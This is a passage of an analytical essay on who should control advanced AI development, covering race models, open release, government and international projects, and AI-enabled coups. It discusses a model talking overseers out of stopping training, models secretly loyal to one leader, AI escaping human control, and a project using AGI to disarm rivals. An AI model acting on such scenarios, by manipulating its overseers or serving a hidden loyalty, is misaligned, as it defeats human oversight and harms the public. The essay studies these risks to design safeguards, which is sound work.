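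The claim that good developers will outcompete bad ones applies best to a contest to build the most powerful system, in which the winner could stop the rest. But a blackmailer who wants to shut down a hospital's computers only has to get past the hospital's defences, not outcompete OpenAI or Google. Hibbard also expected governments to detect secret projects by the resources they used. Governments might well notice a giant data centre, but would not notice someone spending $100 to retrain a downloaded model.

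His best reply was to ask about Alexander's hero, "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" Alexander's argument gives outsiders no way to tell. A developer who keeps everything secret for safety looks the same from outside as one who does so to gain power. But outsiders can investigate a developer's motives without everyone having the weights, so his reply is a better argument for Bostrom's partial openness than for open release.

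### A model of the race

A simple mathematical model shows how competition could push even well-meaning developers to take risks. In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman present in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of

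*c* − *s*

wins the race. Its AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides who wins. If it is small, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning each chooses the precautions that serve it best given what the others do.

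Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk for three levels of knowledge. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take more risks to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the leader looks at its margin over the second team and takes just enough risk to stay ahead. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

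| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the table, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at every level of knowledge. More knowledge also increases the danger, though very little between the last two rows for five teams. Open development could add teams and let each team see how far the others have got. It could also make their capabilities more equal (a smaller *μ*), which raises the risk further.

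These effects have exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and *μ* is large, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. If enmity and *μ* are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Reducing enmity also makes a large difference. If five teams with full knowledge lowered their enmity, *e*, from 1 to 0.25, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 27%, well below the 42% for two hostile teams. Bostrom thought a binding commitment to share the benefits of AI could have a similar effect, because teams that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to rush.

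The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that all teams dislike one another equally and that precautions always slow a team down. It leaves out outsiders who find flaws in a published system and help to fix them. It also does not describe most people who download an open model, such as someone adapting Kimi for an office, because they are not trying to build the first superhuman AI. A release adds to *n* only if it helps another organisation compete for the lead, which also takes a great deal of hardware. The model is therefore a stronger argument against publishing the latest training methods than against publishing the weights of an AI system that is several months behind. Merging teams reduces *n*, and merging them all into a single government project would reduce it to one.

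### One dangerous builder or many dangerous users

Open release replaces some of the danger from a few builders with danger from many users. The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show what the choice depends on. Suppose that 1,000 people or organisations obtain a model, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of seriously misusing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

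1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that if the model stays closed, its builder has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 50 units. If the model is released openly, the expected number of serious misuses among the 1,000 holders is one, so the expected harm equals the average harm from one misuse. Open release is worse if that average is more than 50 units, a twentieth of the harm the builder could cause.

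This comparison favors openness by assuming that publication removes all danger from the builder. If the builder keeps a stronger model and its chance of misuse falls only from 5% to 4%, publication prevents 10 units of expected harm, and openness does worse once an outsider's misuse exceeds 10 units. But the comparison also assumes that outsiders could do no harm without the published model, which counts unfairly against openness. If half of the outsiders' misuse would have happened anyway, with stolen weights or another open model, the threshold doubles.

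Several facts would help settle the real numbers. Download counts are a poor guide to how many dangerous people have a model, since most users are harmless and few can run the largest models. The rate of actual misuse would be a better guide, but developers cannot observe it themselves. Tests like OpenAI's can measure how much a new model adds to what is already available, if the testers adapt the older models just as thoroughly. The harm from each misuse depends on how quickly defenders repair software and how hard it remains to turn biological knowledge into a weapon. Someone would also have to estimate how much a particular release reduces the builders' power, which depends on how far ahead their private models are.

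The answer depends on the model. An open model that helps fraudsters write better emails probably does far less than a twentieth of the harm of a takeover by its builders. A model that could guide a novice through starting a pandemic might let an outsider do as much harm as the builder, and openness would then be 20 times worse under the original numbers. As models become more capable, it becomes more dangerous both to publish them and to leave them to their builders alone.

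## How a government-led project would restrain its builders

Government leadership changes whom the builders answer to but, unlike publishing the model, can keep it secret from outsiders. Of the four conditions for large-scale misuse, it mainly affects the builders' control over training and deployment, because officials outside the project can overrule them on both. It does less to prevent concealment, since the public may see nothing even if officials see everything. It could even increase the project's lead over others if the government merges rival companies or reserves most of the available hardware for it.

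### What changes when the state takes charge

The directors of a private American company appoint its chief executive and can dismiss that person. The president usually appoints the head of a government agency, with the Senate's approval. If the government hires a company to do the work, the government's powers depend on the contract.

| | Private company | Government contractor | Government agency |
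|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The company's directors | The company's directors, sometimes with government approval | The president, usually with the Senate's consent |
| Who owns the weights | The company | Whoever the contract names | The state |
| Who provides the money | Investors and customers | Mostly the government | Congress |
| Who can inspect the project | Regulators, if a law lets them | Also the department that signed the contract | Inspectors general and committees of Congress |

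A US government project would also be bound by the Constitution, which limits what the government may do to citizens but mostly does not restrict private companies. A company can search its users' conversations if its terms of service allow it, but an agency that searched them to find the president's critics could expect a constitutional challenge. Courts can help only if someone finds out and is able to sue.

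Federal agencies also have permanent inspectors, and an AI project would inherit them, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Under a 1978 law, an agency's inspector general can read its records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers. The Government Accountability Office investigates how agencies spend public money. If the project worked under a defence contract, the Secretary of Defense would have to send the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year. They would become public within 60 days, except for material that might threaten national security. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has the technical knowledge to examine an AI project, and suggests a special inspector general like the one who monitored the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

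Public ownership would also weaken the profit motive. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) expect that a public laboratory would never take advertisers' money to promote brands and would train only on properly licensed data. Its staff would get civil-service pay, and those who disliked it could leave. Builders would no longer own shares in the system, so they would have one less reason to misuse it. But public ownership would not restrain builders who want political power, and civil-service pay could leave the project short of good researchers if private companies still paid much more.

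### One decision in a company and in a state project

Suppose the head of an AI project wants the next model to obey the head's orders without question but refuse improper requests from everyone else. In a private company, the head tells the staff who run the last stages of training to reward that behaviour. Someone who objects can complain to the directors, but the head may influence what the directors hear, or control enough shares to replace them. A regulator can step in only if the change breaks a law. Cotra has suggested a legal duty to train models to obey the law instead of the company, but this is still a proposal.

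If a state project had the safeguards that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, more people would be in a position to stop its head from misusing the AI. She does not argue for such a project, but recommends ways to make one less dangerous if the US government decides to take direct control of AGI development.

Before training began, the technical teams would have to present an oversight board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. They would have to present another after the first main stage of training, another before anyone in the project used the model, and another whenever they wanted to give it access to new systems or data. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board.

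A junior technician who noticed something alarming during training could have the run stopped immediately. The request would go to a designated contact, who would be kept away from the model so that the model could not talk them out of stopping the run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. Technicians who disagreed with a decision could also take it to a panel outside their chain of command, with a surrogate speaking for them so that they could stay anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this idea from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and notes that fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using such channels.

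The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it the legal power to forbid a training run. Its members could be chosen like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five people to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, so the AI board would be much more powerful.

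Even so, the board might approve the head's change. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and to stay out of decisions about what the government does with its AI. A model that reliably obeyed the head would be doing what its builders intended, so it could have an excellent safety case. To close this gap, Congress would have to instruct the board to reject any model that is loyal to one person. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves the problem of concentrated power to others. But she wants a plan ready for an "internal coup" by people in the project, since stopping one might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention.

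Her other measures are meant to give leaders honest information and enough time to use it. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe but have no part in managing it. Another team would track foreign AI projects. It would be separate from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress for the risks they had taken. A laboratory would develop ways to verify international agreements, including controls built into AI chips. The project would also limit how much it let AI speed up its research, because research that went 30 times as fast might need 30 times as many hours of human review.

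A single project could apply these rules without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. It would still have foreign competitors, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, even two teams can run a serious risk of disaster if they are hostile to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than today's. A board that did its job would therefore probably have to stop the project for long periods, and presidents who had funded a race might not accept that.

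### Contracts, public ownership and a secret programme

Governments can take control of AI development without buying a company, and some proposals that sound like nationalisation would leave the builders in charge. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. It wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI suppliers to get the Pentagon's top priority rating. All 12 members voted for the report.

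One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts, as the Manhattan Project did. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked about the risk of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Nothing in the commission's list of actions would restrain the people running the programme. If the contracts only paid companies to go faster, the same executives would still decide how to train the models, but with public money.

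Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more concerned with who would be in command. In *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series (2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might work with AI companies as the Pentagon does with Boeing, or the companies might more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture with the state, but he did not expect literal nationalisation. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

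Aschenbrenner thought that a chief executive with superintelligent AI might overthrow the government, and that AI companies' special governance structures had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He pointed out that the US military could already seize power, and that nobody thinks the remedy is to give private companies nuclear arsenals. This is a good argument against leaving such a system to one executive. But it relies on the record of institutions staffed by people, and AI could replace many of those people.

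The original Manhattan Project is a poor model for restraining builders because it was hidden even from Congress and the vice president. Aschenbrenner advised against repeating that secrecy and suggested Senate confirmation for an AI project's key officials. The usual reason for secrecy is to prevent espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, though it acknowledges that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Limiting access to keep out spies can make it harder to restrain builders, because fewer people are in a position to notice misconduct.

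Who holds the model's weights matters more than whether the researchers work for the state. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one, and Aschenbrenner admits that the AI project he expects would be far more private than nuclear weapons production. A government could apply the nuclear rule to AI by keeping the weights and hiring companies for everything else. Or it could run only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, then let several companies adapt and sell the model. No company would then have the model to itself, and government staff would have less opportunity to use it in the outside world.

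Schneier and Sanders want full public ownership, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets. They would turn the companies' research operations into national laboratories under Congress and run the data centres like public water or electricity utilities. Rescuing failed companies would be cheaper than buying successful ones. But the rescue would come when private builders were least dangerous, because companies that cannot make money from AI are probably not close to using it to take over the country.

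*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether governments need to own AI. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet the state mostly just buys these, and often isn't the largest customer. This is a fair reply to the claim that governments end up controlling anything with great military value. The comparison is less reassuring about misuse by builders, because an AI company might be able to use its product to replace the army, which no steel company has been in a position to do.

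### The Genesis Mission

By late 2026 the United States had no government AGI project. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is the programme most likely to be mistaken for one. Officials compared its scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, but it uses AI for scientific research. McKenzie (2025) reported at the launch that it aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

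Through the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy is combining its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform. The work covers six areas, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the first year produced 297 projects. One round of awards in October totaled $159 million, as Graham reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). The mission's chief, Darío Gil, has had to rebut reports that his office diverted other research money to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

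Part of this is government-led AI development, because the department chooses and pays for the projects. But it does not let the government decide what OpenAI or Anthropic trains a frontier model to do. Officials have come closer to that elsewhere. During a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that a president might use it to reserve so much hardware that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

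### Ackerman and Thierer on nationalisation

Nationalisation has support in some unexpected places. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March 2026 that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The journalist Spencer Ackerman and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, have made the opposing cases most forcefully, though not in reply to each other.

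Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, treats restraining AI's builders as a question of sovereignty. A few owners hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction, and the public cannot see inside their laboratories. Some of their own researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could cause human extinction or exaggerating to raise their share value, and Ackerman thinks either would be a reason to take the companies from their owners. The owners also expect their product to eliminate huge numbers of office jobs. He does not trust them to write their own rules. Anthropic has proposed a law that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and Ackerman reads this as permission to cause any harm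 below those thresholds.

He wants the government to seize the companies through the Defense Production Act and pay their owners nothing. After readers mistook his plan for a bailout, he learned that France had paid its industrialists huge sums when it nationalised their companies in the 1980s.

His reading of Anthropic's proposal is unfair, because other laws would still apply to smaller disasters. A seizure without payment would also conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. But his main argument still holds. If these companies are as powerful as they claim, it is strange for citizens to have no say in who runs them.

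In his commentary for the R Street Institute, Thierer also criticises proposals much milder than outright government ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, and officials in the Trump administration have reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them or a portion of their profits. Thierer calls these proposals "soft" nationalisation. He thinks they share outright ownership's mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralised experiments.

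Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which AI products and methods will turn out well. Companies find out by competing, and the bad ideas fail. Under public ownership, officials would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow. Citing governments' record of controlling communications technology, he argues that this would endanger free speech as well as innovation. He argues that broad taxes and general regulations would deal with the real problems at less cost.

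Sanders's plan would affect misuse differently from a profit-sharing deal, because an owner of half the voting shares can replace the chief executive. A government that only receives part of the profits gains no control, and it has a new reason to let the company grow. Thierer is right that competition does more than improve products. Rival companies can examine one another's models for secret loyalties, and nationalising all of them under one authority would end that. But if one company got far ahead of its rivals, competition would no longer protect anyone, and Ackerman has the better answer for that case. The disagreement depends largely on how close the companies stay to one another, and on whether citizens have more control over their government than customers have over a company.

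### CERN and Intelsat as patterns for a shared project

Several governments could also run a project together, so that none controlled it alone. Bostrom lists a "CERN for AI" and an "Intelsat for AI" among the alternatives to an American Manhattan Project, though he has since proposed a model based on private investment.

The member countries of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, share its costs, and each has one vote on its council. That works for a laboratory that publishes its results and has little to sell. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that AGI would mainly have commercial uses, so an organisation that ran a valuable business is a better model.

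Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own system, which would probably have served only rich countries. The US government wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and it disliked the idea of a private monopoly. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, and had the president appoint three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat to own the satellites, with COMSAT as manager.

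Member countries invested in the system, received a share of the returns and had free access to its technical information. By 1969 the system covered the world, using a type of satellite that AT&T had not planned on. Governments had therefore changed what the builders made and whom it served, while private contractors still did the engineering.

### When the other members could outvote the United States

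Intelsat gave each country votes in proportion to its use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, which left 31.4% for the Europeans. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 72.6%, which meant the American votes plus 12.5 points from other countries.

The United States and its three non-European partners, Canada, Australia and Japan, had only 68.6%, so the Europeans could block an important decision if they stayed united. But for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States and those three partners then had exactly the 68.6% needed.

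| Rule | United States alone | All the other members together |
|---|---|---|
| 1964, ordinary decision | Wins with 60.1% | Lose with 39.9% |
| 1964, important decision | Cannot pass it | Can block it but not pass it |
| After 1973, if a simple majority decides | Loses with at most 40% | Win with at least 60% |
| After 1973, if two-thirds must agree | Can block with 40% | Cannot pass it with 60% |

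So in the early years the others could sometimes stop the United States, but they could never force anything on it. New members reduced everyone's share, but Forethought says the American share could not fall below 50.5%. (Its figures fit a starting share of 61% better than 60.1%. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, which would reduce 61% to 50.6% but 60.1% to 49.9%. The results for 1964 are the same either way.)

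In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40% and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. The United States had agreed in 1964 to renegotiate later because it wanted a quick deal and expected its technological lead to shrink. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have much less reason to make that promise. The voting rules also mattered less than they might appear to, since members made most decisions unanimously.

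### MacAskill's design for an international project

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, adapted this system in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls his version a tentative best guess and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential for making advanced chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

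The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that kept to the rules would share 10%, whether or not they joined, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and what to train it to value, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty says the rules should prevent a model from being loyal to any one person or country, which directly addresses the case of the head who wants an obedient model.

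With every share counted, the United States would need another 14.7 points for a major decision, almost everything the other founders have. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American share of those would be

52/77 ≈ 67.5%.

That is just over two-thirds. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. The United States would then need its partners only because of the rule about six founders, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that rule out. This is probably an oversight, but the treaty as drafted might let one country decide alone what the AI is loyal to.

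MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could unlock them without five others. These measures would be stronger than a vote, because a government that ignored the treaty would still need the weights. They would protect stored copies best, because a model in use has to be available on working computers, and half of those would be in the United States.

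### Whether the first AGI project would become a world government

Another reason Forethought wants several governments involved is that whoever controlled the first project to build AGI could in effect govern the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which the project uses AGI to develop far more capable AI very quickly. Unless others stopped it in time, the project could then disarm every army, automate almost the whole economy and prevent anyone else from building a rival. Forethought says only that current evidence cannot rule out progress fast and concentrated enough for this to happen.

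A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could seize it first. But Forethought thinks a seizure would produce a government project anyway, set up in a hurry and without other countries. If a company did get that far, its AI would probably obey the chief executive or a few large shareholders, whereas governments at least have experience of controlling political power. In a project run by several governments, the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

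Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a body representing every country. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought rejects one vote per country because about 100 small countries would each get at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. It also rejects votes based on population, because after AGI a country might create huge numbers of digital citizens to gain votes. Fixed voting shares avoid this problem but could become very unfair over time, so Forethought wants the first arrangement to expire.

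These arguments support preferring many governments to one more strongly than they support preferring governments to companies. A state can seize a company that becomes too powerful, but nobody has comparable power over a state project. Forethought says it is weighing only the world-government scenario.

### Speed, rivals and American consent

Governments are often slow to start. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the full American effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his initial research funding, which was just $6,000. Intelsat took two years from the American law to the first agreement, and Forethought considers that fast. The leading AI companies are only months apart, so two years of negotiation might be too long.

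A shared project would also have more people who could delay it. MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could let competitors get ahead, or that incompetent management could let AI escape human control. More members would also make spying easier. His project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would attempt, so that it would have room to slow down at dangerous moments. But he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and ten times that would be hard for any group of parliaments to approve.

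Enforcement would also get harder as training methods improved. The draft treaty requires members to get permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, about twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. Moonshot later matched Grok 4's score with far less computation. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models, so the project would have to keep lowering the limit and inspect smaller and smaller data centres.

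Countries outside the project that expected it to dominate them could steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up or attack the data centres. Forethought proposes offering them a share of the profits and promising to respect their sovereignty, and MacAskill proposes cutting uncooperative countries off from trade in AI. The promise to respect sovereignty would be hard to believe, because the project might later be strong enough to break it. Britain had a similar problem with atomic weapons. Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed in 1943 to develop the bomb together and to use it only by mutual consent, but in 1946 Congress stopped American scientists from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

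None of this can happen without the United States, which has the leading companies and much of the hardware. MacAskill thinks it might agree in return for money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chip factories depend on. He expects American leaders to make large concessions only if they believe AI is about to improve explosively. But by then there might be no time left to negotiate, so he thinks it is worth working out the details now.

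## How a government project could serve those who run it

Government officials could also misuse an AI project, and they start out closer to meeting the four conditions for large-scale misuse than company executives do. A president already commands the army and police, which an AI company would first have to infiltrate or make dependent on its products. If the president can dismiss the project's head at will, the head also has a strong reason to train the model to obey the president.

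Officials can also hide what they are doing more easily than a company's leaders can, because rules meant to keep information from foreign enemies also keep it from voters. An employee who leaks a company's secrets may lose a job or face a lawsuit, but someone who leaks classified information may go to prison. A government can divide secret work into compartments, so that most people with a security clearance know only their own part of it. If someone sues, the US government can claim the state secrets privilege, which lets courts exclude evidence that would endanger national security and sometimes ends the case.

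A government that merged the leading AI companies would also remove the domestic rivals that could have examined its models for secret loyalties. Most of the experts who could recognise a problem would work for the project and be bound by its secrecy rules.

### When orders no longer need people

Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers who will obey them, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups*. A head of state whose AI workforce was loyal only to that leader would need far fewer of these people. Strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the leader could eventually replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

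A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a plan needs 1,000 people, and that each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

If AI reduces the number of people a plan needs to 20, the chance that none of them refuses rises to 82%. This figure assumes that each person decides independently. Real soldiers watch what their comrades do, but it is still much less likely that someone will refuse when a plan has fewer participants.

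If AI systems replaced 980 of the 1,000 people needed to carry out a leader's order, they would not add 980 separate chances of refusal, because copies of one model tend to make the same decision. The leader could also test the order on a private copy first and have it retrained if it refused. A general who asked 1,000 soldiers in advance whether they would obey would probably expose the plot.

The leader would need to automate only part of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but fear that competition with other countries could rush them into adopting these weapons. A leader could also consolidate power more slowly without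 military AI, by using loyal AI systems in civilian ministries for surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider whether merging Western AGI projects would be worth the risk. They compare how one project and several projects would affect racing, concentration of power and security against theft.

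A single project would face no pressure from a Western competitor to move faster, although teams inside it might still race one another. The benefit could be small, because regulation might also slow a race between companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

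Merging American AI projects under the government could help or hurt the United States in a race with China. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would allow time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel that gain. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

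Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any of the separate companies, and less reason to sell its best systems. It would probably also be closer to the government, because the president can give much more attention to one project than to each of several. Good rules could help, for example by forbidding the project to pay for political lobbying or invest in media companies. But a government can reverse its own rules, whereas a company that stops selling its best model loses customers to rivals.

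A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be stronger and come sooner. If it grew much larger than the separate companies combined, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate. A merger might do more to stop less capable thieves than China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal the model.

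Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They say this guess could easily be wrong, perhaps because nobody can protect several projects from theft or because regulation will fail to slow a race between companies. Their guess also depends on how they compare the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with aims of its own below 10%, and someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a slower race.

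They also considered that China might lack the computing power to respond to a merger. That looks less likely now than in 2024, since a Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on Raschka's measure.

Some people support an early, well-designed merger because they think rising costs will force one anyway. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. If the industry earns revenue *R* and each project costs *C*, then *n* equal projects can all make money as long as

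*R* > *nC*.

On this reasoning, only one project can survive if revenue, *R*, is less than twice the cost of a project. The calculation slightly overstates the prospects for competition, because rivals cut prices, which reduces *R*. Still, high costs alone do not show that only one project could survive. Hadshar and Davidson think the quality of the arrangements matters more than the number of projects, so they would rather improve both options than campaign for either.

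### Which safeguards a leader could cancel

Supporters of a government project can reply that modern states already have overwhelming force, and that constitutions, elections and other safeguards usually stop leaders from using it against citizens. How much protection each safeguard would give depends on who could disable it.

| Safeguard | What a US president could do alone | What would still stand in the way |
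|---|---|---|
| Courts and Congress | Withhold information or ignore a ruling | Judges serve for life, and Congress controls public money |
| Elections | Use AI to influence voters or harass opponents | State officials run elections, and Congress sets the date of federal ones |
| Military AI from several suppliers | Drop a supplier that refuses a request | Procurement law, if courts enforce it |
| AI that must obey the law | Have it retrained, or get government lawyers to call an order legal | Anyone independent of the president who controls the weights or the training |

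Courts, Congress and elections are the hardest checks for a president to remove, because their authority does not come from the president. But judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems loyal to the president had replaced those officials, the president could ignore a ruling without provoking resignations.

Buying military AI from several suppliers is a good defence against a company that has planted a secret loyalty in its product, but it does little to prevent misuse by the buyer. If the president's officials write the specifications, every supplier may deliver a system that puts the president's orders first.

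*AI-enabled coups* also proposes a rule that AI systems must follow the law, but acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. Terms of service that a supplier enforces through the technology itself, and oversight by another branch of government, would be harder to remove. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that the most likely plotters start out wanting only moderate power, and may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. Even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove might therefore prevent the temptation from arising.

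### Atomic energy under civilian control

Secret government programmes before AI show how these checks operated when people still did the work. In 1946 Congress transferred the atomic bomb programme from the army to a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission had to keep a joint committee of Congress fully informed.

American controls on nuclear weapons succeeded on the most important point, since no official has used the weapons to seize power. In 1948, President Truman refused to hand the bombs over to the armed forces. This is some evidence that a democracy can control a dangerous technology, but AI could arrest opponents or run a ministry, and nuclear weapons are not much use for either.

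The commission did much worse at protecting people from its own programme. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, apparently without telling most of them what it was. The last injection took place in July 1947, six months after the civilians took over. Secrecy rules were intended to protect the country from the Soviet Union, but in April 1947 a commission official used them to protect the commission from the public, ordering staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

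In December 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside to test methods for detecting similar Soviet plants. Nobody warned the residents. They learned of the release in 1986, when the Department of Energy published old records under public pressure.

Press reports outlined the plutonium injections in the 1970s, but the public reacted little until 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified some of the patients by name in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. President Clinton then appointed an advisory committee, which reported in 1995 that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Many involved only tiny doses, but the public had known very little about the experiments.

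### Surveillance and the Church Committee

In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the US intelligence agencies. It found that the NSA and its predecessors had obtained millions of international telegrams from three telegraph companies, and that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters. The FBI had run a programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups, and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. The committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had let the agencies gather political intelligence.

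| Abuse | Began | Became public | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1970s in outline, 1993 with names | About 30, or 48 for the names | Journalists |
| Hanford iodine release | 1949 | 1986 | 36 | Old records published under public pressure |
| Copying of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | Senate investigators and journalists |
| Opening of letters | 1953 | 1974 | 21 | A newspaper report, then official inquiries |
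| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 15 | Burglars who took files from an FBI office |

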